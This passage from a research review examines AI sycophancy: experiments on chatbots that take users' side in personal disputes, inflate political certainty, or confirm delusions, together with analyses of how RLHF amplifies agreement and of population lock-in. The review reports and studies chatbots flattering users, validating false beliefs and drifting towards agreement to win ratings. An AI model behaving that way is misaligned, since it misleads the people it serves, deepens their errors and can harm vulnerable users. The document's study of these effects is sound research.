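The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected only Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the writer. The 2,000 posts come from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. All the tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

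### Advice about personal disputes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the Reddit community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real dispute from their own lives.

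Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and critical versions on these seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
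| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After critical advice, 75% of the messages included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may have made it easier to overlook that person's side.

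The effects were smallest in the live chat, even though it took much longer than reading one reply. People know more about their own disputes than about a stranger's, and may already have firm opinions about them. The researchers asked for fairly low-stakes, ambiguous disputes, so the result may not apply to more serious ones.

The second experiment tests whether automation bias adds to the effect. Everyone read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its effect on their judgement was not significantly different. If people deferred more to machines, sycophancy should have had a larger effect when the reply was labelled as an AI's. With about 200 people in each combination of reply and label, the experiment could have missed a difference of roughly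 half a point. Still, the result suggests that sycophantic advice can influence people who have no special trust in machines.

### Why a critical chatbot is a poor stand-in for no chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that, in the live chat, they instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The comparison model was therefore biased in the opposite direction. That is defensible in the imagined disputes, where the community had blamed the writer, but nobody had judged the real disputes, and some of those participants were probably in the right.

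Based on the reported percentages, participants in the live chat rated their own rightness at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so they don't show how much of the difference sycophancy caused. If people who consulted nobody would also have averaged 5.2, sycophancy had no effect and the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. If they would have averaged 4.2, sycophancy caused the whole difference.

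More generally, let $S$ be the average outcome with a sycophantic chatbot, $C$ the average with a critical one and $N$ the average with no AI. Then

$$S - C = (S - N) + (N - C)$$

An experiment with only the two chatbots measures $S - C$. The harm of sycophancy relative to using no AI is $S - N$, and $S - C$ alone is not enough to calculate it.

The same problem affects the debugging experiment. If students working alone would have achieved 20% of the possible improvement, then the high-sycophancy chatbot lowered their result by 15 percentage points and the low-sycophancy one raised it by 29. If they would have achieved nothing alone, the high-sycophancy chatbot did not harm their performance, and the entire difference came from the other chatbot's good advice.

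Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often took a "neutral" reply as approval, since an adviser who doesn't object seems to agree. A group that received no advice would avoid this problem, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a large experiment that included one.

If people are going to consult a chatbot anyway, comparing two versions is still useful because it shows a developer how much the chatbot's behaviour affects them. The sycophantic version in the live chat endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the experiment gives a rough idea of what would change if an ordinary chatbot became much more critical, though not if it became impartial.

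### Political opinions and an off-topic conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, came closer to measuring $N$. In their first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026) describes the four groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The chatbot validated the participant's view in one group, challenged it in another and had no special instructions in a third. The fourth group talked with it about owning cats and dogs, so they heard no arguments about gun control.

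Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The gap between the two chatbots was therefore 4.96 points, and 46% of it came from the challenging chatbot. Without the control group, a reader could easily have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy.

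The sycophantic chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation. They are not errors in the usual sense, because support for gun control has no agreed right answer and a person can have good reasons for a strong opinion. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is a clearer sign of a mistake.

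The version without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbots. Ordinary chatbots could still be harmful, since people in the rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths became more confident when using the default version of GPT-5.1. A default model may confirm someone's guess about a number pattern but give a balanced account of gun control.

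A second experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,019 people, extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third tested validation and facts separately. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, which either validated or challenged them, with or without providing facts. When the chatbots provided facts, people had more extreme attitudes after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the challenging one. Iyer reports no difference between the two versions when the chatbots did not provide facts.

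Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This supports the mathematical models of one-sided evidence, in which users reach wrong conclusions because of the facts they receive, not because of praise. It also suggests that a chatbot could keep most of its effect on political opinions even if a developer removed its flattery.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side, so people apparently noticed bias mainly when it went against their own views. Someone who judges a chatbot's fairness this way would give the sycophantic one too much weight.

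### Whether agreement earns trust

People might discount a sycophantic chatbot's advice if they trusted it less. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro asked people to answer factual questions with either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. Participants had to use the model at first and could then choose whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic version showed less trust in it, both in what they reported and in their choices about using it.

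Cheng, Lee and colleagues found the opposite. In the live chat, people gave the sycophantic version 8% higher ratings for capability and reliability and 9% higher ratings for integrity. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

The type of question may explain part of this. Carro's participants could check the answers and catch the model agreeing with a mistake, but nobody can look up who was right in a private argument. The comparison groups also differed. Carro's used ordinary ChatGPT, while the one in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiment used a model that condemned the user. Sycophancy may have appeared to raise trust in that experiment partly because condemnation lowered it.

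Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some support for this second explanation. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. They asked each version factual questions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the more sycophantic one.

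They then assigned 200 people to one of the versions to discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week. Another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline.

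The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed modest effects, including changes as small as those in the gun control experiment. The accuracy-first version made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than the baseline did. That could be an improvement for someone who was overconfident, but there is no way to tell who was overconfident on these topics.

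In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied a chatbot's sycophancy and friendliness separately in an experiment with 224 people. Sycophancy raised trust when the chatbot was less friendly but lowered it when the chatbot was friendly. Sun and Wang attribute this to how genuine the chatbot seemed, which agreement increased for the less friendly chatbot and reduced for the friendly one.

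A similar pattern appeared in the first dispute experiment. The sycophantic reply raised ratings of the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when its tone was neutral, but this gain almost disappeared when its tone was warm. Yet tone had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A warm sycophantic chatbot can therefore change people's judgement while gaining little trust, so lower trust is not good evidence that people have resisted its influence.

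### Measuring the person's bias as well as the model's

To test for compounding in the statistical sense, researchers need both different versions of the model and a separate measure of each person's bias. The table compares five experiments on this and related points.

| Experiment | Comparison for the sycophantic or skewed AI | View rated before advice? | Separate measure of human bias? | Known right answer? |
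|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | Corrective chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving chatbot | No | No | No |
| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | Challenging chatbot, unmodified chatbot and off-topic chat | Yes | No | No |
| Naveed and Fain, policy topics | Accuracy-first and unmodified chatbots | Yes | No | No |
| von Felten and colleagues, diagnosis | Tool trained on balanced data | Yes | No, inferred from the diagnoses | Yes |

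Recording someone's initial leaning does not measure their confirmation bias. Two students may be equally sure of the same wrong diagnosis of a program, but one may drop it after a single correction while the other explains the correction away. Both would get the same score on a quiz about their beliefs. Rathje and colleagues measured how the conversation affected one human bias, people's tendency to see themselves as better than average. They did not test whether people who started out with more of this bias were more susceptible to sycophancy.

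The imagined disputes provide some evidence of an interaction. Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants' belief that they were right if they had more positive attitudes towards AI. Among participants who considered the adviser more objective, it had a larger effect on both this belief and their willingness to repair the relationship. We would expect such results if trust in the adviser compounds the effect of its agreement. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so some may have considered it objective because it had persuaded them.

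The dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues comes closest to including biases in both the human and the AI. However, the researchers did not measure base rate neglect separately and inferred it from how often participants chose each disease. Participants who considered how common the diseases were should have chosen a cold most often and dengue least often, so choosing the diseases about equally often would suggest neglect.

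The diagnoses therefore measure both the bias and the outcome it is supposed to affect. Someone might also choose dengue often because the symptoms seemed to fit, not because they ignored its rarity. The researchers asked participants to estimate probabilities from 0 to 100%, which could have measured base rate neglect more directly, but they left those ratings out of the paper.

Their measure of reliance would also need to change for a study of sycophancy. They counted how often people switched to the tool's answer when it was right, and how often people kept their own answer when the tool was wrong. Both counts require the person and the tool to disagree at first. When the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the tool or would have given that answer anyway.

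That exclusion is reasonable for a conventional classifier, but a sycophantic model affects decisions mainly when it agrees. In the earlier worked example, the model that repeated the manager's answer half the time agreed with her on 81% of the questions, and this method would discard all of those questions. To measure the effect of that agreement, researchers would have to record whether it made her more confident or led her to stop checking.

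## How errors grow over repeated exchanges

Feedback between people and AI can make an error grow within one conversation, over hundreds of decisions, or through the training of successive models.

### Within a conversation

Within a conversation, a chatbot's endorsement can make the manager surer of her view, and her greater confidence can then shape the chatbot's next reply. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern bidirectional belief amplification and compares the extreme case to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

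One test of this idea used two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six styles that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation began with a worry that colleagues had deliberately left the user out of a lunch. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other (coefficients were 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot).

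The same coefficients mean that a calmer message predicts a calmer reply, so this coupling can also reduce paranoia. The experiment had no human participants, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It shows that the loop can occur between two models, much as simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed it can with an ideal reasoner. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

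Real conversations provide more direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One participant discussed drugs, misdiagnosis and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A third, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

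An LLM labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to write them.

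### What cases can show about frequency and cause

These cases show that delusional spirals happen, but not how often. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The cases also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), substance use was another possible cause of the patient's psychosis. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and recently reported deaths.

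The case report also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate comes from automated analysis and includes people who would have had these symptoms anyway, so it doesn't measure how many people have them because of ChatGPT.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than known cases of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

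In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated as users sought validation, received it and built on it. But when users relied on Claude for moral judgements, such as whether a partner had behaved badly, the pattern usually stayed stable, so repetition doesn't always make the problem grow. The share that escalated may be somewhat overstated, because a conversation that escalates is more likely to qualify as moderate or severe.

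### Which side keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from severe cases of the same kind, again involving 19 people, to estimate how the user and the AI influence each other. Its statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether a later message will too. The effect of each earlier message fades with every turn, and the model estimates, for each of four routes of influence, how strong the effect is and how quickly it fades.

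| Route of influence | Strength (coefficient) | Turns until the effect halves | Average effect on the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column gives the average influence over all messages, converted from log odds. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was by far the largest over time, because it lasted longer and the chatbot endorsed delusions more often than the users did (28.6% of messages, compared with 15.3%).

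A chatbot may endorse a false belief because of sycophancy and then keep endorsing it for consistency with its earlier replies. A test that scores one reply to one false belief would miss the second problem. Mehta and colleagues suggest also testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

The model fitted the logs significantly worse without the path from chatbot to user. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo people whose delusions would have developed anyway. But one message can predict another without causing it, so the evidence is not conclusive. For example, if a conversation turns to a supposed discovery in physics, both sides will probably write about it for a while, and each side's messages will predict the other's.

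A similar objection applies to the chatbot's influence on itself. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who pasted a message into several conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. Standing requests like this could make a chatbot's replies resemble one another, and the model might then count similarity caused by the user's requests as the chatbot's influence on itself.

The loop can also continue between conversations if validation brings people back. Hopkins and colleagues propose a cycle of vulnerability, affirmation and longer use. They cite a four-week experiment with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

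### Across many decisions

People can also pick up a bias from a machine over many small decisions. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

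Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. On new sets, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

The amplification came from noise in the answers, which were right only 63% of the time. When a picture gives little clue to the label, a network can improve its score by choosing the more common one. As an extreme test, the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It answered "more sad" every time, since no other strategy would be right more often. When they used accurate labels and changed just enough of them to produce the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

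Another 50 people then worked with the network that had learned from human answers. They first judged 150 sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the bias and were applying it before they saw the network's answer.

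Participants changed their answer on 32.7% of trials when the network disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment with no partner, people changed their answer on about 4% of trials. Agreement therefore seems to have prevented nearly all of the changes people would have made on their own. A sycophantic chatbot could do harm in the same way, without changing anyone's mind, by making people less likely to reconsider their mistakes.

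The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Other participants then worked with answers from either the network or this second group. The researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled others.

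| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed answer after disagreement | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change (51.5% on average) |

Both the answers and the label contributed to the learned bias. The label had a much larger effect than the answers on whether people gave way after a disagreement, which is good evidence of automation bias. In the experiment on imagined disputes by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, however, the label did not significantly affect people's judgement. People may defer to a machine more readily when judging 12 faces seen for half a second than when judging who was right in a dispute.

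An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right and worked with three algorithms in turn. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. In follow-up experiments with more trials, the improvement and the bias both grew over time. People thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

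Another experiment tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. None of the experiments tested how long the effects last.

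The AI had a fixed bias and did not adapt to the user, so these results don't measure sycophancy. The network gave the same answer whether a person leaned towards "happy" or "sad", so it pulled everyone in the same direction and would make their judgements converge. A sycophantic model would support each person's initial leaning, and people with opposite leanings could move further apart. It would also disagree with people less often, so they would have fewer occasions to change their answers to match its own.

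The experiments also did not test a complete loop. Bias passed from one group of people to a network and then to a second group, but nobody trained another network on the second group's answers. If people only learn to match the network they work with, their bias should level off at about 65%. Whether it would rise above that depends on what the next network learns from them.

### From ratings to the next model

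The slowest feedback loop involves training. Developers commonly show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour agreement, the next model will tend to agree more.

In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that, in the same study, optimising for predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) In the usual reward model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer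 $y'$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Training then makes high-reward answers more likely while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the training.

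Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false claim to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer's reward is then higher by $\ln 1.5$, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger training. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 27% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and about 65% when $\beta$ is 5. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, agreement falls to 3% when $\beta$ is 5. Strong training can therefore turn a slight preference in either direction into a large change in behaviour.

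This example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. When rewards vary, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy under strong training, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this caused behaviour to drift in every setup they tried.

Training forms a loop only if the new model also affects the ratings used to train the next one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, and they often expressed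 regret. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but they may rate a conversation highly after adopting a false belief because they don't know it is false.

The reward used in training can differ from raw ratings, however. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that were harmful. A developer can therefore weaken the loop by choosing a suitable reward, though this preference model didn't actively discourage the behaviour. There is also evidence that users do not want ever more sycophancy, which would limit how far their ratings could increase it.

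### Whether a whole population could lock in an error

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this kind of loop could lock a whole population into false beliefs. In its model, $N-1$ people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each person makes repeated noisy measurements. The AI pools everyone's current beliefs, giving each a weight of $\lambda_1$, and people add its answer to their own evidence with a weight of $\lambda_2$. People treat the answer as independent evidence, but it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

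After one trip from the people to the AI and back, the old confidence returns multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth as new measurements come in. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

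That threshold looks easy to cross if the AI adds up people's confidence as if their beliefs were independent. If it instead averages their beliefs and reports only the confidence of a typical user, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. People would then have to trust the AI's answer more than an equally confident belief of their own, however many users it had. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

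The assumption that people double count is more plausible, since Yousif and colleagues found that people barely discount repeated claims from a single source. But the basic model also assumes that people's trust in the AI stays the same however badly its answers fit their own measurements. Someone who kept measuring 10 while the AI kept answering 20 would probably begin to doubt the AI. Doubting it is harder on a political or moral question, where experience seldom contradicts it so clearly.

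Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it could come from a tendency of the LLM that played every role.

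Finally, the researchers searched WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users over a year, for signs of lock-in. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Over time, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. An analysis of individual heavy users had a similar result, but it was not statistically significant on that measure (p = .07).

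A new version of the chatbot could reduce diversity by feeding users' views back to them, as the hypothesis predicts, or by changing which tasks people bring to it. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean more false beliefs, since views can become less diverse when people abandon their mistakes. A direct test would have to track people's answers to questions with known solutions while successive models learned from their ratings.

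## When AI advice moves people away from their first view

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together. They were testing the prediction that such a chatbot would push people who lean opposite ways further apart by making them surer of what they already think. Some participants' decisions involved no chatbot, so the experiment can compare sycophantic advice with no advice.

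### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. The researchers took the tasks from earlier work by Benjamin Enke and colleagues, so that they could not pick ones likely to favour a particular result. Seven tasks had right answers, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates. Most of the others depended partly on taste or values, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or sharing $3 with a stranger.

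Before each decision, participants said which of two options they were leaning towards, for example sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of cases they then decided without a chat. In the rest they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline version had instructions to be friendly and concise, in the style of ChatGPT, and the more sycophantic version was also told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

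To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 possible arguments and had another LLM mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. The baseline chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it.

Without a chat, the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other was 1.03 standard deviations. It was 0.81 after the baseline chat, a reduction of about a fifth, and 1.00 after the more sycophantic chat, which was not significantly different from no chat. More sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence but did not push the two groups further apart than they were without a chat.

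The researchers had also described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap if it turned out to be sycophantic. Only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. The researchers asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

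| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Change in the gap between the groups' confidence in their leanings | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in certainty, tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
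| Change in certainty, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The changes are in standard deviations, compared with no chat.

### Convergence, accuracy and certainty

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and when nearly everyone in a group would choose the same option, any added randomness makes opposite groups look more alike. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty that one option was better, the convergence across all 30 tasks fell to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, at least marginally significantly in ten of them. Only one task, which measured how much people would pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening, and one such result in 30 tasks could easily be chance.

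People can also converge without becoming more accurate on average. Suppose the correct tax bill is $20,000, and one person estimates $20,000 and another $30,000. If advice moves both to $25,000, they now agree, but their average error is unchanged and the person who was right is now wrong. On questions of taste, convergence can even leave people worse off. A cautious investor and a bold one have good reasons to choose differently, and advice that moves both towards the middle may suit neither.

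On the seven tasks with right answers, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10, but this estimate fell to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences between people and between tasks.

People became more certain after both the baseline chat and the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the rise after the baseline chat as a sign that people had learned something useful. But on tasks without a right answer, certainty rose more after the more sycophantic chat, even though that chatbot stated fewer facts overall and raised a smaller share of opposing arguments. A rise in certainty is therefore weak evidence that a decision improved.

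The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more confident that their initial leaning was in the right direction, although it hardly changed their average choices. A study that recorded only choices would not have detected the increase in confidence. It could still matter later, for example if it stopped the manager from reading the second candidate's references.

### Users who expect some sycophancy

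Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of how biased advice can bring people together. The AI has its own estimate of the best choice, $s$, and shifts what it tells each user by an amount $\beta$ towards that user's leaning. With $d = +1$ for a user who leans up and $d = -1$ for one who leans down, its message is

$$m = s + \beta d$$

The user expects a shift of $\bar\beta$ and subtracts it. Her final choice, $a$, is an average of her initial view, $\mu$, and the corrected message, which gets a weight of $w$:

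$$a = (1-w)\,\mu + w\,(m - \bar\beta d)$$

If the initial views of two opposite-leaning users differ by $\Delta\mu$, advice changes the gap between them by

$$w\left[2(\beta - \bar\beta) - \Delta\mu\right]$$

The 2 appears because the AI shifts its messages to the two users in opposite directions. If users expect the right amount of sycophancy, $\beta - \bar\beta$ is zero and the gap always shrinks.

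For example, suppose one investor plans to put $700 of her $1,000 into the stock fund and another plans to put in $300. The AI's own estimate is $500, but it shifts its advice $60 toward each investor's plan, suggesting $560 to the first and $440 to the second. Both investors move a quarter of the way from their plan toward what they believe the AI's estimate is. If they expect the shift, they correct both suggestions to $500 and choose $650 and $350, so the gap between them falls from $400 to $300. Naive investors take the suggestions at face value and choose $665 and $335, so the gap falls only to $330.

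Even the naive investors converge, because the AI still recommends an amount closer to the middle than either had planned. Their choices would move further apart only if the AI shifted its advice by more than $200, and so recommended more stock than the bold investor already wanted. A chatbot that only softens its disagreement still brings people's choices closer together, so convergence alone is poor evidence that participants were correcting for sycophancy.

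The content of the conversations is somewhat better evidence. Each supporting argument was associated with a shift towards the user's leaning, and each opposing argument with a roughly equal shift away from it. The baseline chatbot gave more supporting arguments, so if people had simply counted arguments, the gap should have widened. The participants behaved as people would if they expected the support and discounted it. But the chatbot also provided facts and calculations, which may have changed people's views on their own.

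In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.07 among people who used it less often. The researchers suggest that frequent users have learned how much sycophancy to expect.

Another possible explanation under the formula is that frequent users give AI advice more weight. If so, they should also react more strongly when a chatbot becomes unusually sycophantic, and they seem to have done so. With the more sycophantic chatbot, convergence fell from 0.29 to 0.04 among frequent users and from 0.07 to 0.01 among the others. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that frequent users gain more from ordinary advice and lose more when the advice becomes more sycophantic. In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, however, sycophancy seemed to do more harm to people who used LLMs less.

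The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations also takes sycophancy into account, but she can still become certain of a falsehood. She has to estimate her chatbot's sycophancy from its replies over many rounds, whereas the investors each receive one message and know from experience how sycophantic chatbots are on average. Chandra and colleagues also measure a different outcome, the rate of rare, extreme errors rather than the average gap.

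Both results can be true. Even in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user moves too far towards her own leaning when a particular chatbot is more sycophantic than she expects. Chandra and colleagues also cite two widely reported cases in which real users came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

### What the chatbot knew that the user did not

Batista and Griffiths found that ordinary chatbot behaviour led people to stick with wrong guesses in their rule-discovery task. The chatbot supplied only number triples, so if it picked triples to fit a participant's guess, its reply contained almost nothing that could reveal the mistake.

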